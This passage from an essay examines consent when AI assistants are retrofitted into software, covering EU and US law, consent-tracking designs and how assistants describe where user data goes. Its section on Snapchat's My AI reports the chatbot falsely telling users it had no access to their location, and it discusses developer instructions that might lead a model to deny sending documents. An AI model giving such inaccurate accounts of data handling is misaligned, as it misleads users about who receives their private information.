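This makes the reasonable-user test less useful against retrofitted assistants than it first appears. A single user may have a good case over a broken promise, but few people will spend six years in court over browsing data. A lawyer would more often sue on behalf of millions of users at once, and the company could then point out that some had read a news report, some had clicked through a notice and some had gone looking for the feature. Plaintiffs also have to show that the company took their own data, as those in *Thele v. Google* found.

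### Consent and changed purposes in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which Article 4 defines as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Two others are that the company needs the data to perform a contract with the person, or that it has legitimate interests that the person's own interests don't outweigh. A company that never relied on consent can't have stale consent, though its users may feel much the same about the change.

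A separate rule, purpose limitation, applies whichever legal ground a company relies on. The company must collect data for specified purposes and may not then use it for incompatible ones. It can use the data for a new purpose if it gets consent or if a law allows it. Otherwise the new purpose must be compatible with the old one, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging this. The table applies them to a letter about the woman's blood tests, which the maker received to summarise and now wants to use for training.

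| Factor in Article 6(4) | Training on the letter |
|---|---|
| The link between the old and new purposes | Weak, since the summary was for her and the improved model is for everyone |
| The context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company | She pressed a button in a program that had kept her documents on her laptop for seven years |
| The nature of the data | Health data, to which the GDPR gives extra protection |
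| The possible consequences for the person | Probably small, but serious if the model repeated details that identified her |
| Safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes | These help, but a rare diagnosis and a town can identify someone without a name |

The link, the context and the nature of the data all count against the maker, while the consequences and safeguards are mixed, so the maker would probably need her consent. It would have a much better case if it wanted to count how often people press "Summarise" so that it could buy enough servers. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible in principle with the original purpose, if the company takes suitable precautions, and a company that trains models might try to describe its work as research.

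The test resembles contextual integrity, particularly in its second factor, but it applies only to data a company already has. Before the 2025 update, the maker had none of the woman's documents, so sending a letter to its server to be summarised is a new collection, and the maker needs a legal ground for it. When it collects the text, it must also tell her who will receive it and why. If it later decides to use the text for something else, it must tell her first.

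### Legitimate interests and Meta's training

Companies that train AI in Europe often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, as GitHub did for its European users. A company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the effects on the people whose data it uses. Those people can object under Article 21, so in practice this basis works as an opt-out.

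Meta tried this with Facebook and Instagram. In April 2025, after a delay of almost a year while the Irish regulator examined its plans, it announced that from 27 May it would train its models on adults' public posts and comments and on what people typed to Meta AI. It excluded users' private messages to one another. Meta notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form.

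A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. On 23 May 2025 the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and that no milder method would have worked as well. The posts were already public, and Meta had taken steps to remove identifying details. The court also gave weight to users' ability to keep their posts out of the training by objecting or by making them private.

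The court decided this in urgent proceedings after only a preliminary examination, so another court could reach a different result after a full trial. There is a reasonable practical argument for the court's approach, since a public post may mention several people and Meta has no way of asking all of them. But Meta could reach everyone who wrote a post through their account, and it did so to announce the training. It could have asked for consent in the same message and trained only on the posts of people who agreed. That would have given Meta far less data, which is presumably why it preferred an objection form.

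The ruling helps the maker of a PDF reader very little. A person who posts publicly on Facebook has chosen to show the words to strangers, while the woman's contract and medical letter were never public. Facebook users could also switch their posts to private, which doesn't help her because her letter was private already. A maker that relied on legitimate interests to train on private documents would find it much harder to show that her interests don't override its own, and the factors in the table would apply again.

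### Reading and storing information on a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, an older European rule best known for producing cookie banners, applies to anyone who stores information on a user's device or gains access to information already there. They must first give the user clear information and get consent. Consent isn't required if the storage or access is solely to transmit a communication, or is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal.

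Chrome's download of Gemini Nano is the simplest case, since the computers' owners hadn't asked for the file. Google could argue that scam protection is part of the service people expect from a browser. But that argument is harder to fit into an exception for something the user explicitly requested, and no court has ruled on this for Chrome.

When the woman presses "Summarise" in the PDF reader, the program has to read the open file, so the exception covers it. The exception probably wouldn't cover the later version that summarises every document as it opens, since she asked only to see the document. Training isn't necessary for either version, so if the program reads a file partly to supply training data, the maker should need her consent under Article 5(3), even if it has a legitimate interest under the GDPR. The maker might reply that it read the file only to answer her and later reused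 the copy on its server, in which case only the GDPR would apply. A regulator would have to look at what the maker had planned when the program read the file.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change several of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones AI Act deadlines is already law. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The part on data protection is still a proposal. The Council announced its negotiating position on that part on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

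Their text adds Article 88bis, on personal data in AI, to the GDPR. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the article would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop and run AI systems. Companies already do this, but its legality has been disputed. In *AI*, noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, including over people who have never used their products and over chats from decades ago.

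Cornelißen, by contrast, expects the weighing of both sides' interests to remain, because the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, which includes that weighing. His reading fits the wording better. But noyb's worry about the practical result is reasonable, because a company that could point to an article naming AI would start from a stronger position than Meta did in Cologne.

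They also disagree about the safeguards. According to noyb, the new article's reference to the right to object adds nothing because that right already exists. This is true for training based on legitimate interests. But as Cornelißen describes the text, people could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Today they generally can't object to processing that a company needs for a contract with them, so users of some assistants would gain a new right.

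For health data and other sensitive categories, the governments want a narrower exception. Such data could be in the training material only incidentally, and a company that found it would have to delete it. If that were technically impossible, the company would have to keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This exception probably would not cover a PDF maker that trained on every document its users summarised, since the company would know that medical letters were among them.

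The governments also want to keep Article 5(3) as a separate rule. They rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their choice once in the browser and make websites respect it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany and France had opposed that plan because they feared it would hurt European businesses. The governments would add exceptions to the consent requirement, including for a company's own anonymous visitor statistics and for the security of a service or device. The security exception might cover Chrome's model for detecting scams, but not obviously for helping people write. Cornelißen doesn't list training among the exceptions.

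The company would have to let users refuse with one click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany thought three were enough. Member states would have two years to put the changes to Article 5(3) into national law.

None of this will happen soon. The European Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the governments, and Rudl reports that it planned to do so in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described its political camps in October as still far apart. By early December its talks had paused because of divisions within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Among the governments, Germany, Austria and Estonia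 voted against the October text, although Germany's objections were more about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment than about AI training.

### The PDF reader under both systems

The woman's case comes out roughly as follows under the law at the end of 2026.

| | Sending her document to answer a request | Using her document for training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No new consent in most cases, if the maker tells her clearly before she presses the button | Opt-in consent for text that the maker collected under a promise not to train; clear notice may be enough for text it collects later |
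| European Union | Usually no separate consent, because she asked for the summary; possibly explicit consent for health data | Probably consent, because the documents are private and training is a different purpose |

On the first question, the FTC's principle from Gateway wouldn't help her, because it protects data that a company has already collected, and the maker had collected none of her documents when it added the button. Her best complaint would be deception. If the policy she accepted still promised that the text would stay on her laptop, sending it made the promise false. If the maker had already replaced that policy and emailed her about it, she would have to argue that a reasonable person wouldn't have understood from the email what the button did.

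The FTC's principle applies more readily to training. Suppose the maker promises in 2025 to delete the text after twelve hours and never train on it, but keeps the text anyway, and in 2027 rewrites its terms to allow training. Applying the new terms to documents from 2025 and 2026 would be a retroactive change of the kind the FTC challenged in 2004. If the maker had deleted those documents as promised, it would have no old text to train on, and it could probably train on new documents after giving clear notice.

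In Europe, the maker's legal position in answering requests is weaker when documents contain health data. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process such data without explicit consent or another specific exception, and the maker can't tell whether a document is a lab report or a recipe until its software has read it. The maker could ask for explicit consent once, before the first summary. Many companies would rather argue that they aren't processing health data deliberately, and the law on this is unsettled.

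The supplier who signed the woman's contract has no contract with the maker and hasn't consented to anything. Under the GDPR, the maker would therefore have to rely on legitimate interests, which might well justify a summary that it deletes after twelve hours but would be a poor basis for training. In the United States, the maker has made him no promise that the FTC could enforce.

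## What an assistant should say about where data goes

For the woman with the PDF reader, asking the assistant where her contract goes is easier than reading a policy or hiring a lawyer. It answers within seconds, in plain language, and she already relies on it to explain the contract. But the model that writes the answer can't detect where her text went, and the maker may have given it no information about that.

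### Why a model may not have the answer

A language model produces text from the text a program gives it, such as her question, the contract and the maker's standing instructions. It doesn't observe the network connection that carried the text, the disk where a server keeps a copy, or the timer that deletes the copy. Anything it outputs about these things comes from its training data or the maker's instructions.

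Training data is a poor guide to where user data goes when an assistant has been added to existing software. Most writing about the PDF reader probably dates from before the 2025 update, when help pages and reviews correctly said it kept documents on the laptop. A model trained on those pages might tell the user that her documents never leave the laptop. She already believes this for much the same reason, so the answer would reinforce her mistake.

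The instructions are a better source if the maker keeps them up to date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps give the model current information, such as the date, at the start of each conversation. The published instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 also include facts about Anthropic's products "in case the person asks". Updates to these instructions don't reach other companies that build products on Claude, so a PDF maker that rents a model has to write its own account of where documents go. If it switches model companies in March and forgets to update the instructions until June, the assistant may name the wrong company for three months.

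A maker can also tell the model to admit ignorance. For some questions about its products, Anthropic instructs Claude to reply that it doesn't know and to point people to the support site. Without such an instruction, a model may guess in the same fluent prose it uses to state facts.

In 2026, the journalist Satyen K. Bordoloi asked Copilot what happens to people's data. Copilot replied that Microsoft doesn't permanently store files just because someone uses Copilot, that by default it may use some prompts and replies to improve its models, and that users can opt out. It listed Word and VS Code, a program for writing code, among the places where its suggestions appear. But Microsoft has several products called Copilot, with different rules. The reply about training may be accurate for someone with a personal account, but it contradicts Microsoft's promise to business customers. The replies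 he quotes also don't mention the history that Microsoft keeps for those customers.

Bordoloi did not check the replies against Microsoft's policies, and one informal conversation can't show how often assistants get this wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to ask each assistant the same questions many times, from personal and business accounts, and score every reply against the policy in force that day.

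### Snapchat's My AI

The best-known wrong answer came from My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into its messaging app Snapchat using OpenAI's models. Snap released it to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to everyone on 19 April. Two days later, Kahn and Robison (2023) reported in *Snap's 'My AI' chatbot tells users it doesn't know their location* that when David An, a software developer and student in Illinois, asked My AI whether it knew where he was, it replied, "I do not have access to your location information." My AI gave another user a similar denial and then the location of the nearest McDonald's. That user's screenshots drew more than a million views. Kahn and Robison got similar results themselves.

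An also published Snap's instructions to the chatbot. They included the user's city and the local time, and told the chatbot not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue".

My AI had the city in its input when it produced the denial, whereas the PDF assistant might lack the fact it is asked about. Kahn and Robison concluded that Snap seemed to have told the chatbot to deny having the location, but the instruction they quote only limits when the chatbot may bring up the location, and a direct question about it surely makes it relevant. The model may have misapplied the instruction as a reason to deny having the location. Or it may have reproduced a sentence that is true of most chatbots and therefore common in training data. Snap could have tested whether the instruction caused the denial by asking the same question with the instruction removed.

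Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Kahn and Robison that the chatbot had not lied, because lying requires an intention and chatbots have none. She still thought it reasonable to expect a chatbot to give straightforward information about its privacy settings. Even if a chatbot can't lie, Snap was responsible for the false statement because it wrote the instructions, chose the model and released the product.

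Snap's spokesperson first said that My AI was experimental and could occasionally give incorrect answers. On 26 April, Snap published a fuller account, *An Explainer* (2023), which said that My AI collected no new location information and could access a user's location only if the user had already shared it with Snapchat. Snap had also changed My AI to make clear whether it had the location.

The point about collection was accurate but left out where the location went next. The UK regulator later described this in ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). Snap sent OpenAI each question along with earlier questions, whether the user was aged 13 to 17, and the user's city if they had allowed Snapchat to use their location. If the question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, Snap also sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement for the reply.

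Someone who turned on location in 2021 to appear on a friend's map had therefore agreed to a different data flow. By 2023, a new recipient was getting their city for a new purpose under the same permission. Snap did show a notice at first use, explaining that My AI might use information people had shared with Snapchat to personalise its replies. An honest answer from the chatbot would have told users more, at the moment they wondered about it.

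### What the regulators decided

The ICO opened an investigation in June 2023. That October it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, and proposed to make it stop processing UK users' data for the chatbot until it had. Snap wrote a much more detailed assessment in November. In May 2024 the ICO accepted it and closed the case without ordering anything. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO's executive director Stephen Almond called the investigation "a warning shot for industry".

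The ICO looked only at Snap's risk assessment and at whether Snap should have consulted the regulator before the launch. It explicitly made no finding about the rest of Snap's data handling, so it did not decide whether My AI's false replies about location broke the law.

In the United States, the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) announced that the agency had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. The investigation grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. The statement mentions risks and harms to young users, but not location. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reported that the complaint wasn't public and that two commissioners opposed the referral. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, who became chair soon afterwards, called the meeting that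 approved it "farcical" in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). Snap told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was based on inaccuracies. The Justice Department does not appear to have taken the complaint to court.

Two states have since sued Snap. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) alleges that My AI receives users' locations even when they turn on Ghost Mode, a setting that hides their location from friends. The app then tells users that "your friends can't see your location". This is literally true, but Utah argues that a reasonable user would take it to mean that tracking had stopped, and that only a help page not linked from the app explained otherwise. Utah also alleges that neither the sign-up page nor the privacy policy mentions OpenAI. Snap called the allegations "misleading", according to Castle Country Radio. Bot Mutiny's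 *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that West Virginia made similar claims on 5 November 2026. The state has yet to prove them.

Utah's complaint gives weak evidence for one claim, that OpenAI receives people's messages. It cites Snap's privacy policy, but the sentence it quotes is about Snap's own algorithms learning from conversations with My AI. The ICO's decision does show that OpenAI receives the messages. A state regulator with the power to investigate apparently found it hard to identify the recipient from the policy, so ordinary users can't have found it easy.

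### Developers' rules on honesty and secrecy

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these could fill the gap that the regulators left. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude, treats honesty as part of ethics and ranks ethics above helpfulness to the businesses that build on Claude. So if the PDF maker instructed Claude to claim falsely that documents stay on the laptop, Claude should refuse.

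Businesses can still tell Claude to avoid a subject. The constitution gives the example of an airline that instructs Claude, "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to". Claude should assume the airline has a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. It should also tell the customer that it can't discuss the weather, so they know to look elsewhere.

Suppose the PDF maker writes, "Do not discuss which companies process documents." It may have an ordinary reason, such as a confidential contract with its supplier. The constitution tells Claude to give businesses less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows, and it says users have some entitlements that no business can override. But Claude would have to judge during the conversation whether hiding the recipient of a medical letter is harmful enough to refuse the instruction, without knowing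 whether the maker names that recipient on its website.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines within fixed limits. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version. Developers rank above users, so it seems an explicit developer instruction could override that rule. That makes sense for a murder mystery game in which the model plays the killer, but it protects someone who asks where her documents go less well than Anthropic's ranking does. Still, a software maker that used this freedom to deny sending documents would probably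 face the same deception claim as one that printed the denial in its privacy policy.

Neither company's rules can give a model information it lacks. If a model repeats the PDF reader's 2018 promise because the promise was in its training data, it isn't lying, so a ban on lying won't prevent the error. The maker has to give the model the correct information.

### The minimum honest answer

A good answer should let the woman decide whether to send a document, and tell her what she can still do if she already has. Contextual integrity covers part of what she needs to know, which is who receives the data and under what conditions. Once she has her answer, the conditions that matter most are whether the document is stored and whether it is used for training. She also needs to know how to stop the software from sending her data, because a right to withdraw is little use without instructions. Since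 the model can't check any of this, it should tell her which parts are uncertain.

| What she needs to know | Her contract | Who has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| What the program sent | All 40 pages and her question | The program, which built the request |
| Where the model ran | On the model company's servers | The maker |
| Who received the text | The maker and the model company, by name | The maker |
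| How long they keep it | Twelve hours on the maker's server | The maker, for its own server |
| Whether they train on it | Neither does | Both companies, in their contract |
| How to stop it | Don't press "Summarise" or ask about the document | The program |
| What remains uncertain | How long the model company keeps its copy | The model company |

The only one of these facts the model can report by itself is the text it received. Even that can mislead her if the maker's server received the whole contract but forwarded only a few passages to the model.

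Makers should be able to collect these facts without much difficulty. In the UK and the EU, a company must assess any data processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and the assessment must describe what the company does with their data. In its final assessment of My AI, Snap stated that it kept conversations until the user deleted them or the account ended, and technical data about each question for up to 180 days. It also identified the data that went to OpenAI and Microsoft. Snap could have given the chatbot a short version of this information.

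Suppose the woman types, "Does this leave my computer?" The assistant might give her false reassurance.

> "No. Your documents stay on your laptop, and nobody else can read them."

It might give her a vague reply.

> "We take your privacy seriously. We process your documents securely to provide our services, as our privacy policy explains."

Or it might give her an accurate one, in which Tarn AI is an invented model company.

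> "Yes. The program sent your question and all 40 pages of this contract to the maker's server, which passed them to Tarn AI, the company that runs the model. The maker deletes its copy after twelve hours, and neither company trains on it. Documents stay on your laptop unless you press 'Summarise' or ask me about them. I can't check this myself. It comes from the maker's notes of 3 June, which don't mention how long Tarn AI keeps its copy."

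The first reply was true in 2018, but it would now do the most damage, because she might open the letter about her blood tests next, with more reason to believe something false than before she asked. The vague reply may contain nothing false, but like the typical policy sentence, it doesn't say who receives the data. She asked a yes-or-no question, and many people would take "securely" to mean "no".

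The accurate reply starts with "Yes", so she can stop reading if that is all she wanted to know. The names let her look up the companies, and the date shows how old the information is. The admission about Tarn AI's copy may make the maker look careless. If that concerns the maker, it can ask Tarn AI and add the answer to the notes.

Even this reply comes too late to keep the contract on her laptop, because the program sent the contract to a remote model along with her question about whether the text leaves the laptop. The program could avoid this by recognising such questions and answering them from text stored locally.

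### When to mention it unasked

An assistant that explains where data goes only when asked would help very few people. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 students use Copilot in a browser, and none asked what happened to their data. Under the constitution, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one a user asked about, which is a rough precedent for volunteering information.

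The case for speaking up is clearest when a user's own words reveal a mistake about where data goes. If the woman writes, "I'm pasting in my test results because this stays on my laptop," the assistant should correct her before it explains the results. It should also tell her where her data will go before it first uses a remote model, and again if a new company begins to receive her documents. A document that seems to contain someone else's secrets may justify a short reminder, although the assistant will sometimes misjudge which documents contain them.

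If the woman asks 20 questions a day and each reply carries a 40-word reminder, she has 800 extra words to read, which takes about three minutes. Over 220 working days this comes to nearly 12 hours. She would soon stop reading the reminders, as people do with cookie banners. If the assistant spoke up only at the start and when the recipients changed, perhaps four times a year, she would read 160 words. This is a good reason to avoid constant reminders, but the assistant should still speak up when she has just stated a false belief.

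A harder objection is that the model will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a million users ask where their documents go and the model answers correctly 95% of the time. It would mislead 50,000 people, who would trust it more than if it hadn't answered. Telling the model to volunteer the information would lead to more errors. A maker can reduce them by giving the model the seven facts in the table and telling it to use nothing else. But My AI shows that this isn't enough, since it had the user's city in its instructions and denied having it. The maker also has to test the replies to differently worded questions, and test them again whenever it changes the model.

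Some makers will object that the answer gives away business secrets. They can reasonably keep private the price they pay, the details of their security and perhaps the wording of their instructions. The wording isn't always sensitive, since Anthropic publishes the instructions for its own apps. Makers have less reason to hide the name of the model company, since Adobe and Microsoft both disclose theirs. If a maker withholds it, the assistant can still say that another company receives the text and that it can't name that company. The woman can then decide whether to send a contract to a company she can't identify.

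### A spoken answer or a fixed label

The maker could also have the program, rather than the model, display a label beside the button, such as "Sends this document to our server and to Tarn AI. We delete our copy after 12 hours." Everyone who uses the feature would see the same words before sending anything.

| | The assistant's reply | A label generated by the program |
|---|---|---|
| When she sees it | After she asks, and often after the text has gone | Before she presses the button |
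| Wording | Can vary each time | The same for everyone on the same route |
| Mistakes | Scattered among users and hard to spot | Shared by all users, so somebody may notice |
| Her own situation | Can deal with "Could my employer read this?" | Can't respond |
| Reading level and language | Can adapt to her | Fixed by the maker |

Fixed wording also leaves a record. When Google removed the promise about its servers from Chrome's settings, Reddit users noticed because they could compare two versions of the same sentence. They could hardly have noticed a similar change in a chatbot's replies. The ICO could likewise see that Snap had taken a warning against sharing confidential information out of My AI's first-use notice, and that the warning appeared only on a support page from May to December 2023.

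A written text can still be wrong for a long time. Four successive versions of Snap's risk assessment recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers. Snap later said this was an error that nobody had noticed as it was copied from one version to the next. Labels can also be accurate but incomplete. On its *Privacy by Product* page, Snap tells users that they can ask My AI for nearby places if location sharing is on. This is clearer than the chatbot's denial in 2023, but the sentence doesn't mention OpenAI.

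A friendly chatbot's answer is a poor choice for the only notice of where data goes, because people may also believe it too readily. Wang and colleagues cite research by Ischen and others in which people who saw a chatbot as more human worried less about privacy and felt more comfortable disclosing information. Snap had told My AI to act as a "kind, smart, and creative friend", but argued in its risk assessment that people would if anything be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO declined to say whether that was reasonable. The research suggests people may instead be less cautious, though Ischen's chatbots may have differed a good deal from My AI.

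The label and the assistant's reply work best when they draw on the same facts. The program can show the label and also pass its facts to the model, so the woman can ask what "our server" means or whether the supplier who signed her contract should worry. If the reply and the label disagree, she should trust the label, and the maker should treat the disagreement as a fault to fix.

The label is also limited because the program can record that it sent 40 pages to the maker's server but can't observe what the server does next. For the label to show that, the server would have to return a receipt listing the companies it forwarded the text to. Even then, the entries for storage and training would only repeat those companies' promises, which the woman couldn't check.

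## How software can ask again

A maker that shows an accurate label beside the "Summarise" button already has most of what it needs to detect stale consent. If the maker also stores the version of the label each user agreed to, the program can compare that version with the current one whenever something changes, and ask the user again only if the data now goes further than she allowed.

### The procedure

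1. When a user agrees to a data flow, the program records the recipients, the purpose, the type of data, how long anyone keeps it, the date and the words on the screen.
2. Before the maker changes anything, on the laptop or on its servers, it describes the new flow in the same terms and compares it with the record.
3. If the new flow adds a recipient or a purpose, takes in more kinds of data or keeps data for longer, the program holds it back for that user.
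4. The program asks her when she first tries to use the feature, and tells her what has changed.
5. If she refuses, everything that worked before goes on working.

For the woman with the PDF reader, the record from 2018 is short. The program displays the text of her documents on her laptop, nobody else receives it and nobody else keeps it. The 2025 update adds two recipients, a new purpose and twelve hours of storage. It would still install, along with any security fixes, and the "Summarise" button would appear, but the code that sends text would stay off. The first time she pressed the button, she would see something like this (assuming that the maker has by now asked Tarn AI about its copy):

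> "Until now, your documents have stayed on this laptop. To summarise this one, we would send it to our server and to Tarn AI, which runs the model. We delete our copy after twelve hours, and Tarn AI deletes its copy once it has returned the summary. Neither company uses it to train AI models."

Below this are two buttons of the same size, "Send and summarise" and "Keep it here". The first sentence matters most, because consent boxes seldom mention the old arrangement. If she keeps the document on the laptop, the program still opens, searches and prints files. It records her refusal too, and doesn't ask again until she presses the button herself.

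Later changes to the reader would go through the same comparison.

| Change | What has widened | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The reader summarises every document as it opens | The data, from documents she picks to all of them | Asks before the first automatic summary |
| The maker wants to train on her documents | The purpose, and probably the storage time | Asks separately, and summaries work either way |
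| A model on the laptop replaces Tarn AI, and the program builds a searchable index | The storage time, since the index outlasts files she deletes | Asks before building the index |
| Another company replaces Tarn AI | The recipients | Asks at the next summary |
| The maker cuts storage from twelve hours to one | Nothing | Corrects the label |

Many software makers will have no record of what a customer saw in 2018. They can usually find the policy that applied when she installed the program, and if they can't, they should assume that she agreed to what the program did at the time.

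### Consent as a log of events

*Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) expresses a similar comparison in description logic, a formal language for stating which categories contain which others, so that a computer can check it. In the paper's model, a person can grant or withdraw consent, and an organisation can collect data or access data it already has. Each consent covers a class of data about one person, for one type of recipient, from a given time. The recipient is a role, such as "advertiser", which stands in for the purpose. The software can look for a matching consent before each use of the data and refuse if it finds none, or it can check the logs afterwards, which catches violations but doesn't prevent them.

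Consent to an old purpose covers a new purpose only if the new one falls inside the old one, which the researchers write as *new* ⊑ *old*. For example, consent to advertisements covers advertisements for shoes, but consent to summarising a contract doesn't cover training a model. In the trace below, T1 to T4 are successive dates, and the maker keeps her documents instead of deleting them.

| Date | Event | Result |
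|---|---|---|
| T1 | She consents to summaries, and the maker collects her contract to summarise it | Allowed |
| T2 | The maker adds training to its policy and tries to train on the contract | Refused, because no consent covers training |
| T3 | She consents to training from now on, and the maker trains on a recipe she summarises that day | Allowed |
| T3 | The maker tries again to train on the contract | Refused, because it collected the contract before T3 |
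| T4 | She withdraws her consent to training, and the maker tries to train on a letter from that day | Refused |
| T4 | The maker summarises the letter | Allowed, because her consent from T1 still stands |
| T4 | The maker trains on the recipe again | Allowed, because her withdrawal covers only later data |

Rewriting the policy at T2 achieves nothing by itself. The final result may still surprise her, because withdrawing consent may not stop the company from using data it already has. Robol and colleagues distinguish a withdrawal that stops only new collection from a retroactive one, which also closes off existing data, and they read the GDPR as permitting the weaker kind. That reading is doubtful, because Article 7 protects what a company did before the withdrawal, and training on the recipe again at T4 is a new use. A maker that asks about training should support retroactive withdrawal,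 which their model handles just as easily.

The model also stops a company from broadening the meaning of terms users have already agreed to. In an example from Robol and colleagues, a company has consent to collect "location", meaning a phone's position according to the mobile network. If the company later adds Bluetooth beacons, which can place someone far more precisely, it has to create a new category for them and keep the old definition of "location", so the earlier consent never covers the beacons. Data whose origin nobody can reconstruct goes into a legacy category, which the company can use under the old terms but can't add to.

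But the maker writes the categories. If the 2018 policy gave the purpose as "providing our services" and the maker lists summarising as one of those services, the software will find a matching consent. Policies are often worded this loosely. In 2012 the navigation app Waze revised its policy to say it might share a phone's unique identifier with advertising networks "for the purposes described above".

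Software can't easily take over that judgement. Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, examined the five factors in the GDPR's compatibility test and concluded that computers couldn't fully automate it but could supply evidence for parts of it, such as the risk of identifying people from coded data. She suggests studying users' expectations by checking whether they perceive a change in how the system behaves. This would catch a summary that suddenly appears but miss training on users' data. Companies have also had little reason to worry about getting the test wrong. In August 2023 Biega found only one case in a public database of GDPR penalties that cited the relevant article, and in that case the company hadn't carried out the test.

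Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Checking one person's history after a simulated year took 6.7 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Checking a million users daily would keep about 78 such laptops running around the clock. The maker could avoid most of this work by checking again only when a user changes her consent or the maker changes its policy.

### How well a first answer lasts

Asking at first use assumes that the first answer will suit later occasions. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested this by giving 131 people a modified version of Android that recorded every time an app used sensitive data such as location or text messages. About once a day for an average of 32 days, the phone described a use that had just happened and asked whether the person would have allowed it. Participants said they would have refused 60%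 of the time.

The researchers then calculated how often different ways of asking would have given people what they wanted. Agreeing to everything at installation, as Android then required, matched the typical participant's wishes 25% of the time. Asking once for each app and type of data, and then reusing the answer, matched them about 84% of the time. However, in an earlier field study by the same group, people's first and later answers differed in about half of cases.

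The 84% also combines two groups of participants. Just over half allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and their first answer was right 93% of the time. The rest varied their answers, partly according to whether they could see that the app was running, and their first answer was right only 64% of the time. When the researchers simulated asking again for each new combination of circumstances, the number of prompts rose from about 12 to 17, but overall accuracy stayed the same.

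Participants knew that their answers wouldn't affect the phone, and they might have refused less often if refusing could have stopped an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues also warn that 84% is probably too high, because real Android prompts often appear when an app requests access without reading any sensitive data. Location and text messages also differ from documents such as contracts. Still, the split suggests how software could ask about an assistant. Someone who first presses "Summarise" on a recipe may not want her blood test results sent to the same place. With a button, she decides each time she presses it, provided that the label stays beside it. She can't do that if the assistant reads each document as it opens, so a single yes is a much weaker basis for automatic summaries.

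Old privacy choices can also stop matching what users want when the setting hasn't changed. Mondal, Yılmaz and colleagues (2019), in *Moving Beyond Set-It-And-Forget-It Privacy Settings on Social Media*, showed 78 Facebook users five of their own past posts each, with the current privacy settings. About 65% wanted to change the setting on at least one post, and they wanted changes to about a quarter of all the posts. The most common setting was "Friends", but the typical participant had four times as many friends in 2018 as in 2009, so the same setting now gave many more people access. This closely resembles stale consent, except that the users had added the new recipients themselves.

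People forget what they have stored as well as what they have shared. In a survey, 100 people each looked at ten of their own files from Dropbox or Google Drive. They had forgotten that half of the files were there. Most wanted to delete at least one, and 13% wanted to stop sharing at least one.

The Facebook results don't support making every permission expire, because users wanted to open up posts about as often as they wanted to restrict them. Out of 100 old posts, roughly 13 were too visible, another 13 weren't visible enough, and 74 were fine, so an expiry date that hid them all would be right about only the first 13. Letting people choose the date in advance doesn't help much, since earlier research that Mondal and colleagues cite found that people often predict their own later preferences wrongly. They propose instead that software pick out the few posts whose settings look out of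 date and let the user decide.

### Rules and switches already in use

Apple can enforce something like the fourth step of the procedure, because it reviews apps and their updates before they reach its App Store. Cult of Mac reports that Apple's rules already required developers to get consent before sending personal information to third parties. The November 2025 version, the first to mention AI, requires developers to disclose such sharing, "including with third-party AI, and obtain explicit permission before doing so". *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that Apple may remove apps that share users' data without consent.

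Apple's reviewers do apply the rule to assistants added to existing apps. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer complained of repeated rejections over a paid AI feature added to part of an app that already did most of its work on the device. The reviewer objected that the app didn't clearly explain what data it sent, say who received it and ask permission first. The developer believed the app had improved on all three points, and evidently couldn't tell from the reviewer's standard wording what was still missing.

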